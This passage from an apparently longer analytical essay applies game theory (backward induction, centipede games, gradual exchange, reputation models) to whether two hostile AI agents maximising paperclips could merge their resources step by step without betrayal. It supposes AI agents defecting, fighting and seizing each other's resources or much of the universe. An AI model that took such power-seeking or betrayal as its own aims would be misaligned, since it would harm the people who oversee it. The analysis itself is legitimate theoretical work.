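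0.75/(1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5

Any k between 0.25 and 1.5 separates the two types. Below 0.25 both types invest, so investing doesn't show which type an actor is. Kydd's game has the same trade-off, but the range here is wide and does not narrow when patient actors are rare.

An AI agent could make a similar investment by converting its factories to a design that only the successor could use profitably. But the model fits a merger poorly in two ways. In the model, only one side's trustworthiness is in doubt, so that side can count on being trusted once it has invested. Two rivals would each have to worry that the other was hostile and would never respond, so the expected reward would again be lower when trust was lower. The patient actor is also willing to give up 1.5 only because it expects the exchanges to continue. In a merger the exchanges end, and near the end patience gives an agent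 no reason to return a favour.

*Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes a signal that does not depend on future dealings. The paper aims partly to explain food sharing among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Better hunters give away a larger share of their catch and often keep only a small part. Martu women told researchers that the reward was the trust and goodwill of the group.

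In the model, one party can give something up to help another. The recipient then decides whether to trust the helper, and the helper can honor that trust or betray it. Some helpers have a stake in the recipient, meaning that they do better when the recipient does well. They lose less on balance by helping, and betraying the recipient would hurt something they value. At equilibrium they help and later honor the recipient's trust, while those with no stake do neither. This works even if the two will never meet again, and the sacrifice doesn't have to benefit the recipient. The more tempting betrayal is, the more a helper must sacrifice to be convincing, which fits the metal example, where a larger prize called for a larger test.

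### What a signal cannot change

An agent with a stake in its partner is much like Kydd's benign type, because both would rather cooperate than exploit, even on the last move. In the second and final round of Kydd's game, a benign player that expects cooperation gets 1 by cooperating and 2/3 by defecting. Two players who have identified each other as benign are therefore in an assurance game, and they can cooperate in that round without any threat of punishment.

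Kydd assumes that benign agents prefer cooperating to exploiting a rival. The first round does not create this preference, and a hostile agent is just as hostile after ten concessions. Concessions can therefore help benign rivals identify each other, but only if the stakes are right and some rivals are benign. If A and B would both rather exploit than cooperate, neither has good intentions to reveal, and each still gains by defecting on the final step.

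## Why might the last irreversible step undo all the earlier ones?

Suppose A and B are both hostile and each knows it. Neither will hand over its last 10 units. That alone would be a small loss, since the nine honest steps before it would still leave each agent 36 better off, compared with 40 for a complete merger. The objection to merging in small steps is that the failure would spread backwards from the tenth step to all the others.

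### Reasoning back from the tenth step

Backward induction solves a game by settling the last move first, using that answer to settle the move before it, and so on back to the first. In the merger, it starts at step ten. Taken alone, that step is a smaller version of the single transfer, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gains 10 by defecting on an honest partner and 4 by cooperating with one. So both agents defect at step ten, whatever they did in the first nine steps.

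Both agents will defect at step ten whatever happens at step nine, so step ten can neither reward honesty nor punish cheating at step nine. Only the payoffs of step nine itself matter, and they are the same as at step ten, so both agents defect there too. The same reasoning applies to step eight and to every step before it. A and B never start, and each ends up with 0.

This changes the choice at step eight, with three steps left. Finishing honestly seemed to be worth 12, more than the 10 from defecting, but 8 of that 12 was supposed to come from steps nine and ten. Without that 8, honesty is worth only 4, less than the 10 from defecting.

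The agents could try to settle for a partial merger, but each such plan gives them a reason to defect one step sooner. If both plan to cooperate for k steps and then stop, each expects 4k. An agent that defects on step k instead gets

4(k − 1) + 10 = 4k + 6

If both agents plan to complete all ten steps, each expects 40 but could get 46 by defecting on the tenth. If both plan to stop after nine, each expects 36 but could get 42 by defecting on the ninth. If both plan to stop after eight, the figures are 32 and 38. The only plan that neither agent has a reason to abandon is to defect from the start.

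A subgame is the part of a game that remains from a given point onward. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Dividing the merger into a hundred steps of one unit does not answer the objection, because the same reasoning applies to the smaller amounts. At step 100, if its partner is honest, an agent gains 1 by defecting and 0.4 by handing over. If its partner defects, the agent avoids a loss of 0.6 by defecting too. Both therefore defect at step 100, so they also defect at step 99, and so on back to step 1. This conclusion is harder to believe with smaller steps, since each agent gives up a gain of 40 because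 defecting at the last step is worth an extra 0.6. The next section covers whether a last step that small could still stop a merger.

The irreversibility of the steps is part of the problem. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied partners who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. This helps by preventing them from reversing earlier steps, but it also means they can punish cheating only by withholding future increases. At the final step of a merger, no increases remain to withhold, so cheating can't be punished.

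### Where the argument comes from

David Hume described a two-step version of this problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the neighbour expects no help in return once the first farmer's harvest is in. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests.

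The repeated prisoner's dilemma is about as old as the single-round game. In their 1950 experiment, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. The mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of their report. He distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, and suggested that people could not reason backwards through a hundred moves.

According to Kamiński (2017), backward induction gained its high standing from Harold Kuhn's work in 1953 and from the economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection in 1965. Critics attacked it in the late 1970s, and Selten himself provided one of the most awkward examples.

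Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) concerns a company with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) sets out the payoffs. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

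The chain shares all 20 markets, although common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Fighting three and deterring the other 17 would earn the chain 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market. But in the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share, and the rival will open. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, argues that a reputation for ferocity is therefore worthless in the nineteenth town, because the last rival will open anyway, and that the same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and all the earlier ones.

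The chapter also mentions a Nash equilibrium in which the chain plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters, so the chain loses nothing by making the threat. But the chain would not carry it out in the last town, and subgame perfection rules out such threats. In a merger, a reputation for honesty has the same weakness as the chain's reputation for ferocity, since it helps an agent only while the partner's later choices depend on it.

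Rosenthal introduced a second example, now called the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the game continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small version with five one-dollar bills on a table. The players take turns picking up one or two bills. The game ends when someone takes two or the bills run out, and each player keeps what they picked up.

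If both always took one bill, the first player would end up with $3 and the second with $2. To solve the game, start from the fourth move, when two bills are left. (On a fifth move, the first player could only take the last bill.)

| Move | Player | Bills on the table | Final total from taking two | Final total from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second | 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | First | 3 | $3 | $2 |
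| 2 | Second | 4 | $2 | $1 |
| 1 | First | 5 | $2 | $1 |

In the last column, we assume that the other player will take two bills on the next move whenever that pays. Taking two is then better on every move, so the first player takes two bills immediately and ends the game. The second player gets nothing, and three dollars stay on the table. The ten-step merger is a longer centipede game if A and B take turns and stop for good after a betrayal.

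Computer scientists had the same problem when designing programs to exchange secrets. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) considered a secret divided among several agents, who can recover it only by pooling enough shares. Each agent's first priority is to learn the secret, and its second is for as few others as possible to learn it. If everyone is supposed to broadcast at the same moment, an agent gains nothing by sending its own share and may help others, so nobody sends anything.

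Halpern and Teague proved that spreading the exchange over many rounds doesn't help if all the agents know an upper limit on the number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to send anything in the last possible round, so nobody has a reason to send anything in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The result also covers two parties trading secrets, which, like the metal in a merger, can't be taken back. Every protocol for fair exchange that Halpern and Teague could find had such a limit. They avoided the problem by making the number of rounds random, which the next section discusses.

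### What the argument depends on

The conclusion that a merger unravels depends on four conditions. First, both agents must know which step is the last, or at least a point by which the steps must end. If the metal comes in indivisible units, for example, a merger of 100 units can take at most 100 transfers. The limit can be very remote. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) points out that a protocol protected by encryption has a known limit, because even a slow computer could break the code given enough time. In theory, the players could reason back from that date to today.

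The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that such remote limits cause unraveling. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will never make more than a trillion transactions. To act on this, they would have to work out the exact day on which their future dealings stop being worth protecting, and each would have to count on the other to have made the same calculation. Backward induction cannot start without a known limit, and the next section discusses whether a merger could be arranged without one.

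The second condition is that the last step is a prisoner's dilemma. It is not one if A and B are both benign and know it. If A goes first at step ten, it can count on B to match, so it hands over its units. The same reasoning applies at step nine and at every earlier step, so the agents complete the merger. Backward induction extends cooperation at the last step to all the earlier ones, just as it would extend defection.

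One hostile agent is enough to spoil this. If A knows that B will keep its last 10 units, A does better to keep its own, however benign A is. The section on doubt about a rival covers the harder case, where an agent does not know which kind of partner it has.

Third, a defector must have nothing to lose outside the merger. By the earlier arithmetic, a penalty just over 6 would secure the last step and all the earlier ones. Losing future trade with the other agent could serve as the penalty, but a merger is meant to end the agents' separate existence, so they would have no future dealings to protect. In this respect merging is harder than trading. Schelling mentions that parties to an agreement once exchanged hostages, and each agent might similarly deposit something that the other would return after the final step. The sections on rival states and on AI agents cover which penalties are available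 in practice.

Finally, the agents' payoffs and reasoning must be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. At step ten, A needs to know only its own payoffs. At step nine, it also needs to know that B will defect at step ten regardless. At step eight, it needs to know that B knows the same about A. Each earlier step adds another layer, so a merger in a hundred steps requires far more layers of knowledge than one in ten. The reasoning is still valid with more steps, but it relies on more assumptions that could be false.

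The conclusion follows if every step in the reasoning holds. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that, in a broad class of games, common knowledge that the players are rational leads to the backward induction outcome.

Rosenthal doubted that players could be so sure of each other, and showed how quickly a little uncertainty can build up. In his version of the centipede, players usually choose the better of two options, but they slip more often when the difference is small. At the last move, stopping is better by 1, and the player stops with a probability of 90%. One move earlier, the other player gets 8 by stopping and expects 7.3 from going on, so stopping is better by only 0.7. As we work back towards the first move, the chance of going on keeps rising, and it reaches 100% before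 we get there. A 10% chance of a slip at the last move is therefore enough to make going on the better choice at the first. The section on doubt about a rival examines how much uncertainty it takes to keep cooperation going, and the section on experiments reports how far people and AI models get in such games.

### The last step and the decisive step

So far, each agent has been able to protect whatever it has not yet handed over. If an agent loses that ability partway through, the other could seize the rest by force. The step that makes this possible is the decisive one, and it may come well before the final step.

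Suppose 20 of each agent's 100 units form a single block that nobody can split, such as a data centre. The agents hand over the other 80 units in eight steps of 10 and exchange the blocks last. On the last step, each agent gains 8 if both hand over their blocks. If only one does, the defector gains 20 and the victim loses 12. The merger still unravels, but preventing this now requires a penalty of more than 12, which is double the threshold in the ten-step example.

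If the block is merely large, the agents can hand it over first and finish with ordinary steps of 10. But suppose each agent's block also runs its defences, so that an agent that gives up its block while its rival keeps one will lose everything else it still holds. Moving the blocks forward then makes matters worse:

| Units each agent still holds when the blocks are due | Gain from finishing honestly | Gain from defecting | Victim's result over the whole merger |
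|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (blocks go last) | 8 | 20 | +20 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| 100 (blocks go first) | 40 | 100 | −60 |

If the blocks are transferred first, the merger is effectively a single transfer. Wherever they come in the schedule, a hostile agent gains more by defecting at that point than by finishing, so backward induction starts there. Neither agent expects to reach the later steps, so dividing them more finely would not help. Nor would a penalty just large enough to deter cheating on the final 10 units.

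*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyses a similar problem between states. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the land each holds now determines its chance of winning a war later. A state that gives up land therefore makes itself easier to threaten. Even so, Fearon found that the states avoid war if they can divide the land as finely as they like and the odds of victory shift smoothly with each transfer. Under those conditions, the threatened state can always make a concession that it prefers to fighting.

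Peace on these terms can still ruin the smaller state. If a little extra land greatly improves a state's chances in war, the larger state can gradually take the smaller one's territory until almost nothing is left. If extra land matters less, the concessions tend to stop at a roughly equal division.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a large jump in the odds of winning. Fearon's example is two states separated by a river, each with its capital on its own side. A state can defend itself as long as it holds all of its own bank, but once it loses any part, its rival can conquer it. The stronger state might be willing to promise to take only a small strip, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise once it was across, so the weaker state may prefer to fight at once. War can also happen if land comes only in indivisible pieces. When one state is dissatisfied enough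 to fight over the current division, a rival that cares enough about the future will go to war rather than give up even the smallest piece, although patience usually helps cooperation.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by states that fear a first strike, and in disputes such as the one over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. For A and B, the alternative to merging may therefore be worse than the 0 they get by staying apart, because an agent that sees a decisive step coming might attack while it still can.

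A merger differs from Fearon's game in that both sides give up resources, which keeps them level as long as both are honest. But equal steps matter more as the agents' holdings shrink. If each agent starts with 100 units and gives up ten at a time, one that defected on step one would hold 100 units to its partner's 90, while one that defected on step nine would hold 20 to its partner's 10. If an advantage of three to two is enough to win a war, an agent could win by defecting on step eight, when it would hold 30 units to its partner's 20. With steps of one unit, this danger would not arise until each agent had only three units left. Smaller steps therefore help here, unless the last 20 units cannot be divided.

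All this assumes that the successor turns metal into paperclips and thumbtacks as it arrives, and never uses it to fight. A successor that kept the metal would hold 140 units by the start of step eight, far more than either agent, and could compel both to finish. Neither agent would then gain anything by cheating on the last steps. The section on AI agents discusses whether A and B could trust a successor with that much power before the merger was complete.

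## Can a merger be completed if the last step is tiny or has no fixed date?

A hostile agent defects on the last step of a merger because nothing comes after it. If there were no last step, or if defecting on it gained too little to be worthwhile, the argument that the earlier steps also unravel would lack its starting point. Economists have studied both ideas, usually for a buyer and a seller or for several people paying for a shared project. Suppose again that A and B are both hostile and that each knows it.

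### A merger with no last step

Lockwood and Thomas, whose partners can punish a cheat only by withholding future increases, let cooperation go on rising for ever. Write c_t for the level that both partners are due to reach in period t, π(own level, partner's level) for a partner's payoff in one period, and δ for the discount factor. A partner will make the increase due in period t if

π(c_(t−1), c_t) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(c_t, c_t) + δ π(c_(t+1), c_(t+1)) + δ² π(c_(t+2), c_(t+2)) + …

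The left-hand side is the payoff to an agent that cheats by staying at last period's level while its partner moves up to this period's, after which neither moves again. The right-hand side is the payoff from keeping to the plan.

Under this condition, cooperation can never reach its limit, because nothing would deter a partner from skipping a final increase. So every increase needs another one after it, and since the total is limited, the increases must eventually shrink.

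In the metal example, an agent that defects on a step of x_t units gains x_t and then nothing more. An agent that carries on gains 0.4 for each unit in this step and in all the later ones. The condition becomes

x_t ≤ 0.4 × (x_t + δ x_(t+1) + δ² x_(t+2) + …)

In the fastest plan that satisfies this condition, each step is 0.6/δ times the size of the one before, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, each step is two-thirds of the previous one. The first three steps are 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 units, and each agent's running total over the first five steps is about 33, 56, 70, 80 and 87 units. Neither agent ever hands over all 100 units, but each has less than one unit left after the twelfth step.

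At the first step, an agent loses 20 by handing over 33.3 units, but this lets the later steps go ahead. Discounted to the present, those steps contain 20 + 12 + 7.2 + … = 50 units, and the agent gains 0.4 on each, or 20 in total. The loss and the gain are also equal at every later step, because each is a smaller copy of the first.

Patience matters because the reward for honesty always lies in the future.

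| Discount factor | First step | Each step as a fraction of the one before | Units handed over after five steps | Each agent's gain, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39.4 | 0.61 | 92 | 39.4 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 87 | 33.3 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 0.86 | 54 | 14.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An agent could gain as much as the first step by defecting at once, and the fastest plan makes that step just large enough that defecting and merging are worth the same. The gain from merging therefore equals the first step. At 0.6 or below, each step would have to be at least as large as the one before, and the 100 units would eventually run out, so the agents never start.

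Shortening the periods has the same effect as making the agents more patient. A discount factor of 0.9 over a year is equivalent to about 0.991 over a month, so if A and B take monthly steps instead of yearly ones, each gains 39.5 instead of 33.3. The agents also lose little by taking turns. Lockwood and Thomas show that partners who alternate can never do better than partners who move together, but in the linear case the difference disappears as they become more patient.

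As δ approaches 1, the steps approach 40, 24 and 14 units, the same sequence that Sandholm's rule for safe exchange gave for the sale of files. That sale still broke down at the end because files can't be divided indefinitely, whereas the agents here can always divide what they have left.

These payoffs leave out the danger that a defector will use its advantage to fight. An agent that defects on the first step of the two-thirds plan holds 100 units to its partner's 67, and defecting at any later step would give it the same three-to-two lead. If that is enough to win a war, the defector can take everything. A and B can reduce the lead by going more slowly, since the condition also holds for plans whose steps shrink by less than a third each time. For example, if they handed over a tenth of what remains at every step, a defector would never hold more than ten units for every nine of its partner's.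 This slower plan reduces each agent's gain from 33 to 21 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only from 39 to 37 if the agents are very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99.

### Stopping short

In the metal example, each unit costs the same to give up as the last. Lockwood and Thomas get a less hopeful result when the cost rises smoothly. In one of their examples, a partner's payoff in each period is

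c_j − c_i² / 2

where c_i is its own level of cooperation and c_j the other's. The first bit of cooperation costs almost nothing. As the level approaches 1, which is the efficient level, a further bit costs the giver nearly as much as it brings the receiver.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the best plan that the partners can sustain starts at a cooperation level of 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, and levels off at 0.8. It stops there because, near full cooperation, the joint gain from going further is tiny, while what a partner saves by cheating is still large. To deter cheating at a level c, each increase has to be about c/0.8 times the one before. The increases can shrink while c is below 0.8, but above it they would have to grow, and the partners would soon overshoot any sensible level. On average, each partner gets 0.4 per period instead of the 0.5 that full cooperation would bring.

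This loss is also smaller when the partners are more patient. In this example, cooperation approaches a level equal to the discount factor, so at 0.99 it comes close to 1. But at any fixed discount factor, the partners remain at least a set distance short of 1, however long they continue.

A merger could follow this pattern if each agent first hands over what it needs least, perhaps spare metal, and leaves what it minds losing most for last. Two hostile agents might then settle into a partial merger, in which a successor controls most of their resources and each old agent keeps a reserve.

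It would help if each agent could take back a little of what it had given. In their working paper, Lockwood and Thomas let each partner reduce its cooperation by a small fixed percentage per period. A cheat can then do more damage, but its victim can also punish it more severely by gradually withdrawing what it has already given. For small percentages, the heavier punishment outweighs the extra damage, and sufficiently patient partners can move to full cooperation at once. In a merger, the successor would return a few percent of an agent's metal on request. But an agent that could always reclaim its metal would remain a separate party with its own bargaining power, and merging is largely meant to end that separation.

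### When the last piece is the valuable one

An unfinished merger does little harm in the linear case because the missing part is worth little. Lockwood and Thomas also describe a case in which it is worth a lot. Each side's cooperation ranges from 0 to 1, and each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and gives the partner a benefit of 1. But when the giver reaches exactly 1, the partner's benefit jumps from 1 to 2. If both reached 1, each would get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per period.

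However patient the partners are, they never realise the jump, because it benefits only the receiver. A partner that completed its own share would be giving something up for no further reward. Their average payoff therefore gets no higher than about 0.5. A merger would be like this if A's last unit contained the software that makes the other 99 useful. B would want it badly, but a hostile A would have no reason to send it.

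The result changes if completion also rewards whoever makes the last contribution. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) models people who contribute to a shared project over several periods. Everyone benefits from each contribution, but each person's benefit is worth less than the contribution itself. When the total reaches a target, everyone also receives a bonus.

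*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) describes a small version with three people. Each person has six chips, and each chip is worth 10 cents to its owner. A chip in the common pool pays each of the three people 5 cents, so its owner loses 5 cents by contributing it. If the pool reaches 12 chips, everyone gets a bonus of 10 cents.

With a single round of giving, the project fails. The bonus makes up for the loss on only two chips, so nobody will give more than two, and three people giving two each would put only six in the pool. With four rounds, they can succeed by each giving one chip per round and stopping if anyone holds back. Someone who sticks to this plan ends up with 90 cents, 70 from the pool and 20 from the two chips they kept. Quitting earns less, 70 cents in the first round, 75 in the second, 80 in the third and 85 in the fourth.

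This plan works even though everyone knows which round is the last. By then the pool is one round short of its target, so each person's final chip earns them 5 cents from the pool plus the 10-cent bonus. That is more than the chip is worth to them, so they give it without any threat of punishment. The prospect of the bonus also gives them a reason to contribute in earlier rounds, so backward induction now supports cooperation in every round.

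The same approach works for the ten-step merger. On the last step, an agent gains 4 by handing over its 10 units and 10 by defecting. If each agent also receives a bonus of 6 once both have handed over everything, handing over the last units is worth 10 as well. Any larger bonus turns the last step into an assurance game.

Smaller steps reduce the bonus that the agents need, just as they reduced the outside penalty. A merger in a hundred steps needs a bonus of only 0.6. Smaller steps cannot stop the unraveling by themselves, but they can allow the merger to be completed when there is even a small bonus.

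A bonus might come from the agents no longer having to guard against each other. Both may have to spend metal on defences until neither has anything left to hold back. But the bonus deters defection only if the defector forfeits it. If the successor would work nearly as well with 190 units as with 200, B could keep its last 10 and lose almost nothing. As in any assurance game, mutual suspicion can still stop the merger.

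What each partner would get if cooperation stopped also limits how fast the project can grow. Duffy and colleagues describe a related game by Compte and Jehiel, in which players take turns either ending the project or contributing more to it. Each contribution raises what the other player gets if the project ends there. If one player gives too much at once, the other may gain so much by ending the project that it has no reason to continue, so players give only a limited amount at a time. Even then, if completing the project brings no extra benefit, nobody will make the last contribution, and so nobody will make the first.

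In the laboratory, Duffy and colleagues found that people gave more over four rounds than in one, as the theory predicts, but did so with or without the bonus. But a later experiment, listed in Millersville University's *Dissemination of Student Publications*, found that completion benefits were crucial to finishing a project. People's behaviour in such games is therefore weak evidence of how a bonus would affect two agents that calculate exactly.

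In Admati and Perry's "subscription game", contributors pay only if the pledges reach the target, so nobody can lose money on an unfinished project. The last contribution can therefore be worth making for its own sake. But Martin and Schlag (2017) point out in *Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River* that somebody has to hold the pledges or return them. Two rivals with no outside enforcer have nobody to do this.

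### An end that nobody can predict

Halpern and Teague avoided a known last round in exchanges of secrets by making the number of rounds random. If no agent can tell whether the current round is the last, none can safely plan to cheat in the last one.

However, an unpredictable end is not enough for a merger. Suppose A and B exchange 10 units at a time, and another step follows with probability q. If this could go on indefinitely, an agent would gain 4/(1 − q) on average by staying honest and 10 by defecting, so both would stay honest as long as q was at least 0.6. But ten steps use up all the metal, whatever the value of q, so both agents know there can be no eleventh. Metal runs out as the agents hand it over, whereas a secret can come out all at once in a round nobody could have predicted.

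If the exchange has no fixed last step, the steps must also shrink over time. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, showed this for a seller who invests in something that only the buyer can use, with no contract to make the buyer pay. The seller invests in small instalments and waits for the buyer to repay each one before making the next. After each instalment, the relationship breaks down with some fixed probability for reasons outside either party's control.

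The buyer pays only to get the later instalments, so each instalment has to be smaller than the last, as in the sale of files. Under the plan that is best for the two together, the buyer repays exactly what the seller spent. The buyer then gets all the gains, so it has the most to lose by not paying.

In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, the ideal investment is 1, and the chance of breakdown is 10% each time. The first instalment is 0.20, but it achieves 70% of the best possible welfare because the early part of the investment is the most valuable. After five instalments, the investment has reached 0.49 and welfare 91%. If the relationship never broke down, the investment would approach 0.81 rather than 1, but welfare would approach 99% of the maximum. As the chance of breakdown falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the ideal.

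A 10% chance of the merger breaking down after each step has the same effect on the agents' incentives as a discount factor of 0.9. The steps are again 33, 22 and 15 units, and each agent again expects to gain 33 instead of 40. But the merger now stops after the first step one time in ten, with two-thirds of the metal still held separately.

The plan works only if no instalment is known in advance to be the last. Pitchford and Snyder stress that their equilibrium does not depend on the risk of breakdown, and that a higher risk leads to less investment. But the risk explains how a real project can end without a known last instalment, since it makes the relationship practically certain to stop after some finite number of instalments.

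But the steps in a real merger cannot keep shrinking forever. With the two-thirds plan, each agent has 0.03 units left after twenty steps, and eventually the remainder reaches the smallest amount that anyone can transfer. Both agents can work out beforehand when this will happen. If they care about that last amount as precisely as the theory assumes, they have a known last step again, and the merger unravels.

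### Ignoring the last half-unit

The economists Simon Martin and Karl Schlag propose that players ignore gains that small. In their models, a player departs from the agreed plan only if it would gain more than some threshold ε. An ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium is a plan from which no player could gain more than ε by departing at any point in the game. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium.

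In a merger of n equal steps, defecting is most tempting on the last step, where an agent gains 60/n by doing so. An agent that ignores gains of half a unit or less will therefore complete a merger in 120 equal steps of about 0.83 units each. It would gain less than 0.2 by defecting with two steps left, and at any earlier step it does better by continuing.

The proposal works only if the transfer is divided into small steps and agents ignore very small gains. Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, note that an agent that ignores a gain of half a unit would still defect on a single transfer, where it stands to gain 60. If agents care about every gain, dividing the transfer doesn't stop the unraveling.

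Equal steps make this slower than necessary, because only the last step has to be so small. Earlier steps can be larger as long as enough of the merger remains to deter defection. The shortest plan is built backwards from the end, with each step as large as the agents' incentives allow. For A and B it has nine steps, of roughly 27, 30, 18, 11, 6, 4, 2, 1.4 and 0.8 units. In one of Martin and Schlag's examples, a buyer and a seller who ignore gains of 1% of the total surplus need 50 equal rounds but only 18 unequal ones.

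The 2017 paper requires even less of the players. Both can act exactly in their own interest until the final move, and only the party that makes that move has to forgo a small gain. Suppose A and B take turns and B moves last. Even if A won't forgo the smallest gain, it will give as much as 1.39 units in return for B's last 0.83, because B's units are worth that much to A.

The last step works best when one side gives up almost nothing and the other gains a great deal. Martin and Schlag take their title from the problem of when to pay a ferryman. If the passenger pays before the crossing, the ferryman might not finish it, but once ashore, the passenger will not want to pay. The solution is for the passenger to pay at the dock to be let off, since the ferryman gives up almost nothing by letting someone off. Handing over the key to a house works the same way. Martin and Schlag suggest that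 someone selling a bicycle by post could keep back the joint that holds the handlebars until the buyer has paid in full.

Lockwood and Thomas's partners faced the same situation and never made a final transfer that would have brought the other side a large gain, but a ferryman who ignores trivial losses will open the gate. The more the last act is worth to the receiver, the more the receiver will do beforehand to get it.

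A and B could try to design their merger this way. Suppose an agent's metal is useless to the successor without a password. Both agents hand over all their metal in the first step and send their passwords in the second. By then A can no longer use its own metal, so withholding the password saves it only the effort of sending a message. Defecting on the first step is also unprofitable, because if B keeps its metal, A keeps its password, and B gains nothing instead of 40.

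Two weaknesses remain even if nobody can break the locks. First, if B defects on the first step, it gains nothing, but A loses the use of 100 units, and B might want that loss if it expects to fight A later. Second, an agent that holds the last password can demand more for it, just as a ferryman at the dock could ask for a second fare and the passenger might pay. Martin and Schlag assume that the parties break off if anyone departs from the plan, but a passenger in the middle of a river can't credibly threaten to leave.

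### Does this answer the objection?

Martin and Schlag give several reasons why a player might pass up a small gain. It might dislike breaking a promise or looking greedy. Working out how to cheat might take more effort than the gain is worth. The player might also want to keep the option of dealing with the other party again, or be unsure how the other party would react.

Each of these amounts to a penalty for cheating that the payoffs left out. An agent that ignores gains of up to half a unit acts exactly like one that cares about every gain but would lose half a unit by defecting. In that sense the proposal assumes away part of the objection, which holds only if a defector has nothing to lose outside the merger.

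Some of the reasons also fit people better than AI agents. An agent able to plan a merger has presumably already worked out how much it would gain by defecting at the end, so ignoring that gain would save it no effort. It may feel no embarrassment about defecting, and after a complete merger, the two agents have no future dealings to protect.

A small loss from defecting can deter A on the last step only if that loss doesn't shrink with the step. Suppose A cares slightly about B, giving B's payoff a weight of 1%. If A cooperates on the last step, it loses 0.6 per unit and B gains 1 per unit, which A values at 0.01. A defects whether the step is 10 units or a millionth of a unit, because its loss and B's gain shrink in proportion. Martin and Schlag therefore assume that players care about each other only as long as nobody has cheated. If A stops caring about B after the first betrayal, A loses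 a fixed amount by defecting, however little it takes. B gains 40 from the merger, so with a weight of 1.25% A loses half a unit by defecting, which is enough to deter it if the steps are small enough.

An agent that counts even a small breach as a breach would therefore complete the merger, but one that weighs each breach by its size might not. Assuming that a rival is the first kind of agent is a substantial assumption about its character, though a much weaker one than assuming it is the benign type, which prefers to cooperate even when the whole merger is at stake.

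The threshold can also be very low. If the agents ignore only gains of up to half a millionth of a unit, they need 120 million steps of equal size. If the steps shrink, the shortest plan has only 36, because each step can be up to about two-thirds larger than the next. The last step is less than a millionth of a unit, so the plan works only if the agents can divide what they hold that finely. This is easy enough with metal, but may not be with control over an AI system.

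An agent might not have even so low a threshold. If A and B are dividing a large part of the universe, a millionth of a unit could be several galaxies. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips has no natural point at which a gain is too small to count, so it might break its promise for half a millionth of its resources.

Still, the proposal seriously weakens the claim that rivals can never merge in steps. That claim holds only if both agents will take any gain, however small, and each is certain that the other will too. If either agent has a tolerance above zero and the other knows it, they can complete the merger using small enough steps. Mutual defection from the start is also still an equilibrium, so tolerance makes the merger possible but does not guarantee it. Two exact maximisers with a fixed last step, no bonus and no penalty would still not begin to merge.

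## Can doubt about a rival keep cooperation going until near the end?

Unraveling requires each agent to be certain what the other will do at the last step. Suppose A is hostile but thinks B might be a reciprocator, an agent that hands over its units at every step, including the last, as long as its partner has been honest so far. A could gain 10 by exploiting a reciprocator at step ten, but only if A has been honest at the first nine steps.

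Take the last two steps of the ten-step merger, and assume for now that B is sure to hand over at step nine whatever its type. If A defects at step nine, it gains 10 and the merger ends. If it waits, it gains 4 at step nine and then defects at step ten, which brings another 10 if B is a reciprocator and nothing if B is hostile. With p as the chance that B is a reciprocator, A does better to wait if

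4 + 10p ≥ 10, or per unit of metal, 0.4 + p ≥ 1

so p must be at least 0.6. Few rivals would trust each other that much. But the chance needed is far lower when more steps remain.

### The 1982 model

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how a small doubt can sustain a long stretch of cooperation. Two players, A and B, repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. A believes with small probability p that B can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying A's previous move. Otherwise B is an ordinary hostile player.

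The proof begins with what a hostile B loses by revealing itself. A tit-for-tat player never defects first, so if B defects first, A knows that B is hostile, and cooperation unravels for the rest of the game. In the metal example, B would gain at most 10 from that defection and nothing in later rounds.

A can always hand over units until B defects and then stop. With m steps left, this plan is worth at least 4pm − 6 to A, because A earns 4 per step with a tit-for-tat player and is betrayed at most once by a hostile one. A hostile B that imitates tit-for-tat copies A's moves one step late, so its total is within 16 of A's. When m is large, B therefore gains more by imitating than the 10 it could take at once.

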